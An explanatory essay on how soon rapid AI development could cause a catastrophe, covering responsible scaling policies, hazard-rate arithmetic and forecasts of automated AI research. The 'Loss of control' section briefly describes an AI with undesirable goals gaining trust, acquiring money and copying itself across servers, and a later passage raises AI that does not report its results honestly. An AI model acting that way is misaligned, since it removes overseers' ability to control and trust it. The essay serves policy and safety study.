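# How soon could rapid AI development cause a catastrophe, and does an early risk justify regulating now?

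## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) or study its safety think its rapid development could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. They disagree about how likely that is, whether part of the danger is only a few years away, and whether even a small early risk gives governments a reason to regulate before the evidence is complete.

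In October 2023, Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately because the expected risk was so large, "including some risk of a catastrophe surprisingly soon". Christiano, a safety researcher, then headed the Alignment Research Center and had previously led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

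That sentence makes three claims:

- The total risk from rapid AI development is large.
- Some of the risk falls surprisingly soon.
- A sufficiently competent state would therefore regulate at once.

A person could accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they might think the total risk is large but that nearly all of it comes after 2040, or they might accept that there is an early risk but doubt that any state could write useful rules in time.

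Christiano didn't give a number for the total risk in the post, but a nearby passage suggests it was near 10%. He guessed that very good safety policies might cut the risk tenfold, then granted that critics could fairly object to private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion from the same month, seems to have read him the same way. This participant's own estimate was "somewhat higher than Paul's", too high for such policies to bring it down to 1%.

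### Responsible scaling policies

The remark about regulation was almost an aside. Christiano wrote the post to defend responsible scaling policies (RSPs), because people kept asking him how they related to law. An RSP is a developer's published rule that links dangerous capabilities in its models to the protections it must have before it goes further. METR, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), gave the idea its fullest early description. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the time it went by the name ARC Evals. It wanted each policy to cover five things:

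- limits: which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe
- protections: which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk
- evaluation: how the developer will catch early warnings
- response: whether the developer is ready to pause
- accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word

In one of METR's examples, a model can guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help and that no one could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it couldn't block requests for that help, it would keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

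Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) mainly concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They tie protections to test results because nobody could predict when particular abilities would arrive. Dario Amodei made this point on behalf of Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said that AI's general improvement was nevertheless predictable, and that the computation behind it was growing about eightfold a year.

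Neither Christiano nor METR offered RSPs as a replacement for law. METR edited its page in late October 2023 after readers worried it would give the impression that they were one. Christiano expected that some companies would never adopt a voluntary policy and that nobody would properly supervise those that did. He was not neutral on RSPs, since METR credits him with much of their intellectual content. The idea spread, and a little over a year later Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had something like an RSP, according to *The current state of RSPs*.

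Christiano gave two examples of rules that governments would already have been writing if they had shared his view of the risk. They might require frontier developers to add protections before training models larger than those that existed, even if the protections would take a long time to build. Or they might limit how fast the computation used in training grows, so that society faced more gradual change and fewer surprises. He thought a lasting global pause would reduce the risk further but was unlikely.

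The early risk matters to this argument because it bears on when to regulate. A large total risk is enough to justify regulating at some point, but regulating *immediately* also requires either a real chance of disaster within a few years or a belief that good rules and protections take years to put in place. Christiano's examples suggest that he held both. The word "competent" also matters, because it leaves open what an incompetent state should do. One commenter on the post thought the whole idea pointless without global policing, arguing that China would carry on in hidden facilities whatever it had signed.

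### What "surprisingly soon" meant

The phrase refers to unlikely early cases, since a catastrophe within a few years would not have surprised Christiano if he had expected one. He was writing about *expected* risk, presumably in the statistical sense of an average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. An improbable early disaster can still add a good deal to that average.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), from the same month, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy. He took this to mean an AI that could capture roughly a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. These were not forecasts of a catastrophe or of AGI (AI that can do nearly all the work people do). He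 thought that for such an AI to exist by 2030, AI would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview. His figure for job-level AI by 2030 would therefore have been somewhat above 15%.

The most likely answer on these numbers was "after 2040, or never", at 60%. By Christiano's count, 2030 was six years and three months away, so the 15% averages about 2.4 percentage points a year. The next 25 points cover ten years, or 2.5 points a year. The yearly probability is almost constant through 2040, which fits his remark that his probability was less "bunched up" on one particular year than Amodei's seemed to be. He said he would not have been surprised if he gave "really crazy stuff" in the next year the same odds as Amodei did, or higher.

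Christiano's forecast was that flat because he knew of no trend linking a model's size to its ability to do research or replace a worker. He agreed that bigger models would be smarter, but he couldn't rule out either a quick arrival or a long delay. He gave even odds that a model with about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective training computation would be smart enough to stand in for people. He also gave even odds that it would fit into their jobs without a lot of extra work.

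The figures are too rough to rely on heavily. Christiano called them "pretty made up" and said they were six to nine months old. When Patel pressed him on how they fit together, Christiano found that they implied something like 60% by 2040, and he had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection. Even at 60% by 2040, 2030 is still well into the early tail of the forecast. The chance of a catastrophe is any of these numbers multiplied by the chance that AI of such power leads to one.

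Christiano wrote in 2023 that the risk from AI was low enough for a company or country to defensibly continue development, provided it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to rising danger. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause until developers were better prepared. A reply in the thread that appears to be his describes a "small but non-negligible risk" from models below ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's policy called for much tighter security. The reply's author would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections around any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released earlier that year.

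### One chance in a thousand

Another reply gave a numerical estimate of the risk from existing models. Its author is almost certainly Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The writer mentions helping draft the testing method in Anthropic's policy, and METR's page links to Barnes's views on regulation and pauses next to Christiano's.

Barnes agreed with nearly everything in the post. Her reservation was about the AI agents of the day, language models set up to carry out tasks by themselves, which still failed at many tasks. She put the chance that the right scaffolding and fine-tuning would overcome their key limitations at "maybe ~1/1000". Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples. Both can make a model more capable after the expensive main training run, and even after its release.

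She concluded from this that carrying on was defensible for an individual company or country but not sensible for the world. If she ran the world, she would neither scale up the current systems nor release their weights publicly.

Barnes's estimate covers only the chance that existing models had far more ability than anyone had drawn out. A catastrophe would also have required further bad luck or malice, so her implied chance of disaster from those models was lower than 1 in 1,000. She gave the estimate in parentheses in a forum comment, without showing how she reached it, and it concerned models that developers have long since surpassed. It is still worth remembering because such a small probability was enough to concern her. She and Christiano both thought the immediate risk was small, yet both would have stopped development in an ideal world. Her comment emphasizes the difference between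 what one developer can defend and what everyone together ought to do. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, she said she would expect the world to reject even a 1% risk of destroying civilization in exchange for getting AI's benefits sooner.

### Two other statements from the same month

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went further than Christiano in print. His *We're Not Ready* (2023) put the risk of "a world run by misaligned AI", or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon and on something like the current path. The range is so wide that the lower bound is the most informative part, and Karnofsky himself summarized the risk as "above 10%". He also saw a better than 10% chance that transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as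 the industrial revolution did, would arrive within a few years. If both figures apply to the same AI, multiplying the lower bounds gives a chance of more than 1% that AI built in those few years would end up running the world against human intentions.

He was already worried in 2023, for a reason similar to Barnes's. He found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better techniques applied after training, would produce a model that posed catastrophic risks. The possibility of theft made this worse, since thieves could keep improving a model that had seemed harmless when they stole its weights. Protections such as information security might take years to build, and alignment might need scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could plan.

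Karnofsky would have paused frontier AI development worldwide if it had been up to him. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that were politically realistic. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, but that a patchily enforced executive order, likely to end with the next change of government, would be bad. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader did not accept his premise and compared him to a man who announces, without telescope data, that an asteroid will strike within 12 months.

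The third statement of that October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had far more signatories and no probabilities. It was a joint paper by a group of prominent scientists, and *Science* published a revised version the following May as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In that version, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2024) asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next", which could mean any time from the near future to the late 2030s. A participant in the thread under Christiano's post called the very similar phrase in the October text a severe understatement, and gave better than even odds that AI would pass humans in *all* critical domains in that time.

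The paper's more useful argument on timing is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, though Bengio and colleagues asserted this without calculating it. To allow for uncertainty about dates, they proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which are similar to responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

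### Loss of control, and what counts as a catastrophe

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues described two ways this could happen. An AI system with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers as computer worms do. People might also hand over control, because companies and armies that insisted on checking every AI decision would lose to rivals that did not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists AI agents operating outside anyone's control as a possible new danger. According to the report, methods for managing such dangers are only beginning to emerge.

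"Catastrophe" is a looser word, and people set very different thresholds for it. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by a commenter under Christiano's post, covered cases where an AI model "directly causes large scale devastation". Some forecasters count any event that kills 1 million people, while others count only events that kill 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. An *existential* catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Karnofsky's world run by misaligned AI could meet that definition with most people still alive, in which case a count of deaths would miss it.

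Christiano used the terms "a catastrophe", "an irreversible catastrophe", "a global catastrophe" and "extinction" in a single post without defining any of them. His sentence about a catastrophe happening surprisingly soon therefore doesn't specify how severe the event would have to be. The claim is much easier to defend if a million deaths would count than if only human extinction would.

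## How is the chance of a catastrophe by a given date worked out?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe usually give a probability by a date, for example 5% by the end of 2030. This is the cumulative risk, the chance that the catastrophe will have happened by then. It depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

To get the cumulative risk, add up the hazard rates for every month or year in the period and call the total H. Then

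P = 1 − e^(−H)

where P is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard rate of 1% a month for a year. H is 0.12, and P comes to about 11%. The answer is a little below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the later months matter only in the futures that reach them safely. The gap grows with the risk. At 10% a month, H is 1.2 after a year, but P is 70%.

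Hazard rates can also change quickly. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A constant rate with the same overall risk would be about 0.08 a month, which is far too high for the start of the period and far too low for the end.

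The same arithmetic works for the arrival of a new capability. Christiano gives a 15% chance of an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, so his forecast adds nearly the same number of percentage points each year. The hazard rate still rises, from about 2.6% a year before 2030 to 3.5% a year afterwards, because the later 25 points fall within the 85% of futures in which that AI has not arrived by 2030.

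### Combining the date of arrival with the risk afterwards

Forecasters can estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive and how risky each year will be once it exists. They can't work out a hazard rate by counting past AI catastrophes on this scale, because there haven't been any.

In an invented example, a dangerous capability has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, always at the start of the year. The risk of catastrophe is zero before the capability arrives and 4% in each year from then on.

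By the end of 2027, only an arrival that year can have caused a catastrophe, so the cumulative risk is 10% × 4%, or 0.4%. By the end of 2028, a capability that arrived in 2027 has had two years to cause one. The chance of getting through both years is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2%, which leaves a risk of 7.8%. A capability that arrived in 2028 has had one year. The cumulative risk is therefore 10% × 7.8% plus 15% × 4%, or about 1.4%. The same method gives 2.9% by the end of 2029 and 4.8% by the end of 2030. The last figure breaks down like this:

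| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival | Years of exposure by end of 2030 | Risk by then, given this arrival | Share of the total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 4 | 15.1% | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 15% | 3 | 11.5% | 1.7 |
| 2029 | 15% | 2 | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 10% | 1 | 4.0% | 0.4 |
| Total | 50% | | | 4.8 |

The chance of arrival reaches 50% at the start of 2030, so that is the median arrival date. A planner who uses only the median sees no risk before 2030 and then 4% during it. This is close to the correct total of 4.8% by the end of 2030, but it wrongly places all of the risk in that year. More than nine tenths of the 4.8% comes from futures in which the capability arrives before the median date. An early arrival also adds more to the total than its probability suggests, because it leaves more years in which something can go wrong.

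The 4.8% is an average over futures with very different risks. If the capability arrives in 2027, the risk of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 15%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, which is as likely as not, the risk by that date is zero.

### Should the headline be "10% by year X"?

A median date doesn't show how much risk comes earlier. Greg Colbourn (2022), in the forum post *AGI x-risk timelines*, therefore proposed that people who forecast AGI lead with the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, and treat that date as the deadline for being prepared. Colbourn borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that humanity would be doing much more about a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years than it was doing about AI. In the invented example, the rule would move the headline date from 2030 to 2027.

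*AI Risk timelines* (2026), an update published that January, put the 10% date in the same year, citing an aggregate of forecasts from prediction sites. By then Colbourn wanted a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, with the 10% date as its deadline.

Colbourn is right that the median is a poor guide for planners, because forecasts of AI arrival tend to have an early peak and a very long tail, which no single date describes well. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates as an example. Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, but the median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, but in an August 2026 interview Ord told Robert Wiblin that it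 could arrive within nine months.

Planners in other fields already prepare for unlikely events. Defense planners, for example, develop responses to contingencies while still disagreeing about how likely they are, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that AI developers take an "anytime" approach, made up of protections they could build into current development if AGI came before 2030.

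The 10% date leaves out how dangerous the arrival would be. If the arrival dates in the example stay the same but the yearly risk rises from 0.4% to 40%, the cumulative risk by the end of 2030 rises from 0.5% to 34%, while the 10% date remains 2027. Colbourn saw this gap and, in the 2022 post, asked for a survey with two questions: by what year does AGI have a 10% chance of arriving, and what is the probability of doom if it arrives in that year?

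The definition of AGI causes a related problem. A commenter on the 2026 post objected that one of the underlying forecasts concerned a "weak AGI" that only had to pass four tests: a version of the Turing test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do all four would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. The commenter answered that a company could train one model on exactly those tasks, in which case the forecast could come true with an AI that poses almost no danger. I think the commenter has the stronger argument, because nothing in the four tests requires an AI to be able to do research.

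Ord avoids the problem by defining the threshold by its consequences. AI crosses it when it is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Another problem with a 10% date is that it should pass without incident nine times out of ten. Ord worries that people will hear any named year as a prediction and dismiss whoever named it if nothing happens by then. A more useful date to publicize might be the one by which the risk of *catastrophe* passes a chosen level, such as 1%. With the arrival dates in the example, the risk passes 1% in 2027 if the yearly risk is 40%, in 2028 if it is 4%, and only after 2030 if it is 0.4%.

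### State hazard and step hazard

The example assumes that danger builds up year by year for as long as the capability exists. Some dangers don't work like that. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with separating two kinds:

- State hazard builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation. An asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, simply because there is another year in which it could.
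- Step hazard comes from moving into a new situation. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, where the danger comes with the transition, however many years people wait before making it.

Frontier AI plausibly involves both state hazard and step hazard. In Gan's model, state hazard comes from using an AI model of a given capability, because each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

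More of the risk comes early if it is concentrated at arrival. Suppose that arrival in the invented example carries a single 10% risk and that the years afterwards are safe. The cumulative risk is then 1% by the end of 2027, 2.5% by the end of 2028, 4% by the end of 2029 and 5% by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is close to the earlier 4.8%, but the 2027 figure is two and a half times as high as before.

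The distinction between step and state hazards also separates the date of arrival, which determines when exposure begins, from the speed of progress, which determines how long people live with each level of capability before the next. In another invented case, developers build three models in a row. Each new model brings a step hazard of 0.05, each month with any of them brings a state hazard of 0.005, and the danger ends after the third model's turn.

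A slower path can be safer by an early date but more dangerous overall. If each model's turn lasts four months, H is 0.15 from the steps plus 0.06 from the months, and the total risk is 19%. If each turn lasts a year, the steps still add 0.15 but the months add 0.18, and the total risk is 28%. After the first year, however, the slower path has a cumulative risk of only 10%, while the faster one has already reached its full 19%.

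That comparison assumes that nobody learns anything from the extra two years. If safety research during that time halved both hazards throughout, the slower path's total risk would fall to 15%. The research would need to cut both hazards by about 36% for the slower path to match the faster path's total risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes the same trade-off and concludes that the answer depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is.

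In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) take the argument further for technology in general. They define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can never raise the total risk, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. If all the danger comes from a series of risky experiments, as in Russian roulette, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only skipping some of them reduces it.

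Both results depend on strong assumptions. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. This case matters for AI because laws, institutions and some kinds of research may take years to develop, however fast the models improve.

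### When early arrival means less preparation

The original example used a 4% yearly risk whatever the arrival date, but the two may be correlated. If the capability comes early, there will have been less time for safety research and for writing rules, so each year with it may be more dangerous.

Suppose the yearly risk is 7% if the capability arrives in 2027, 5% if in 2028, 3% if in 2029 and 1% if in 2030. The average, weighted by the chance of arrival in each year, is still 4%. The table compares this with the original example and with the reverse case, in which early arrival is safer.

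| Cumulative risk by the end of | 4% a year for any arrival date | Early arrival riskier (7%, 5%, 3%, 1%) | Early arrival safer (1%, 3%, 5%, 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 2029 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 2030 | 4.8% | 5.6% | 3.9% |

The correlation between arrival date and risk matters most for the early years. If early arrival is riskier than late arrival, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 is more than three times what it would be if early arrival were safer. By the end of 2030, it is less than one and a half times as high. A forecaster who multiplies an average chance of arrival by an average risk would miss this effect.

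The strength of the correlation is a guess. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if superintelligent AI had arrived that year, and assumed that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, the risk would be only three points higher for arrival in 2027 than for arrival in 2030, a much slower decline than in the table. The paper calls its estimates very uncertain, and they predate most of the recent growth in AI and safety research.

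The correlation could also run the other way, with later arrival being more dangerous. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, summarizes one reason. If computing hardware keeps improving while the key ideas for advanced AI are missing, a lot of computing power will be available when somebody finds them. AI could then improve very fast, leaving people less opportunity to respond. Competition between firms can also link the arrival date to the risk. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk given arrival, depending on the size of the market.

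Extra preparation is also more valuable for futures in which AI arrives early, because less preparation will have been done by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Its model assumes diminishing returns, so that doubling the total work on a problem halves the value of one more unit of work.

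Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. Their median answers implied that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they thought people could judge 1.5 times better what work would be useful for the early scenario, and that the late one would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the late scenario.

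Cotton-Barratt then tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. This reversed the result, making work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. The inputs were also rough, with only five estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive, ranging from 1.4 to 30 times.

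## How soon could AI become capable enough?

When the risk begins depends on when AI gains dangerous abilities. Many forecasters focus on when AI research will be automated. People now improve AI by writing code, thinking of better training methods and running experiments to test them. If AI does more of that work, the next model comes sooner and can do even more of it. Every later ability would then arrive earlier, including those unrelated to AI research. Safety research might also speed up, but nobody knows whether it would keep pace.

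The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. It now forecasts three milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
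- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

The takeoff is the time from the first milestone to the third, and superintelligence lies beyond the third. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected progress from full coding automation to superintelligence to take about one year, and Eli Lifland expected it to take about two (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). A forecast for the Automated Coder is therefore a forecast of when rapid progress might begin.

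### The uplift calculation

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) bases its preferred method on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. With an uplift of 2x, engineers write code twice as fast as they would without AI. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the method subtracts one from the uplift and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate.

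Months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x for AI to count as an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

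The weakest input is today's uplift, because estimates of it vary so much. A METR study published in February 2026 found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment about how to weigh these estimates.

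The doubling time is based largely on two surveys of Anthropic staff, which put uplift at 1.25x and, about seven months later, 4x. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

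Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Lifland and colleagues agree that staff probably have this bias, but reply that the bias would have to be growing to explain such a steep trend. That answers the objection about overestimation, but the two surveys also measured different things. The AI Futures Project notes that the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from that change.

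The table changes one input at a time. Some values come from the evidence above, but the 10-month doubling time and the 10x requirement are only illustrations.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x now, 5 months, 20x needed) | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
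| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift needed is 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the AI Futures Project's full model, adds less than four months to the wait, because the extra speed is already growing fast by then. The doubling time matters more because the wait is proportional to it. Errors can also add up. The date is May 2027 with an uplift of 4x today and a doubling time of 3.5 months, but September 2032 with an uplift of 1.2x today, a doubling time of 10 months and a required uplift of 32x.

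### The early tail

The full model adds a feedback loop, in which AI that speeds up research also speeds up the growth of uplift. It uses two other methods to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. One extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, using a guess at how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

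Each forecaster weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result by judgment. Their August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

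The three forecasters disagree far more about later dates for an Automated Coder than about early ones. Their medians are up to 26 months apart, but all three gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within about ten months of publication. Under any of these forecasts, a government that wanted to prepare for such an early arrival would have had less than a year.

These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed it down, the resulting delay would not prove the forecasters wrong. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this assumption in August, after finding that its members had not been consistent about it.

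All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it seems because he chose the inputs to each method, so an overly optimistic view of AI progress could have made all the dates too early. Members of the AI Futures Project tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift result before setting his own uplift inputs. The project acknowledges that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

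The time-horizon method is also uncertain because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In the December 2025 version of the model, Kokotajlo set the requirement at three years and Lifland set it at about 125 years. At the 5.5-month doubling time they both used then, that difference alone shifts the forecast date by about two and a half years.

They also assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's December model objected that such a trend eventually reaches infinity, which no finite system can do. Kokotajlo replied that an infinite horizon would only mean that AI could do tasks better than people no matter how long both worked. Anyone who preferred an ordinary exponential could set the model to use one, with a lower time-horizon requirement. Using uplift avoids much of this dispute, which is one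 reason the group now gives it the most weight.

Lifland's forecast was later than the model's for two reasons. The model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and it assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, whereas AI companies might struggle to get enough training data, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment in 2025, when the previous model predicted a slightly harder coding milestone for December 2028 and he chose 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

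Halstead raised a different bottleneck. AI might become technically able to do the work before companies can trust it to report its results honestly and pursue what they actually want. This lack of trust would already have limited uplift to some extent, but the effect could grow if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill.

### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions since *AI 2027* came out.

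| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | early 2030s |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April 2025 dates are not strictly comparable, because the group had not yet settled on the Automated Coder as its milestone. Both forecasters' medians were already later than the scenario's dates when they published it. Even so, one reader of the December model said they trusted the group somewhat less because of the delay.

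The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median therefore moved about two years earlier in the eight months between December and August, and it will probably move again.

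The group also checks its forecasts by comparing real progress with *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

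By August 2026, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

This average can hide how far uplift was behind the scenario. Uplift lagged much more than the other measures, and it matters most because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. The AI Futures Project says the lag is partly because it has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. It accepts that uplift is behind schedule, but thinks a single speed describes the gap poorly. Some other predictions also failed. For example, the scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this.

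### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much stronger evidence of how fast AI was speeding up AI research became available in November 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

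METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, that score grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

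Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

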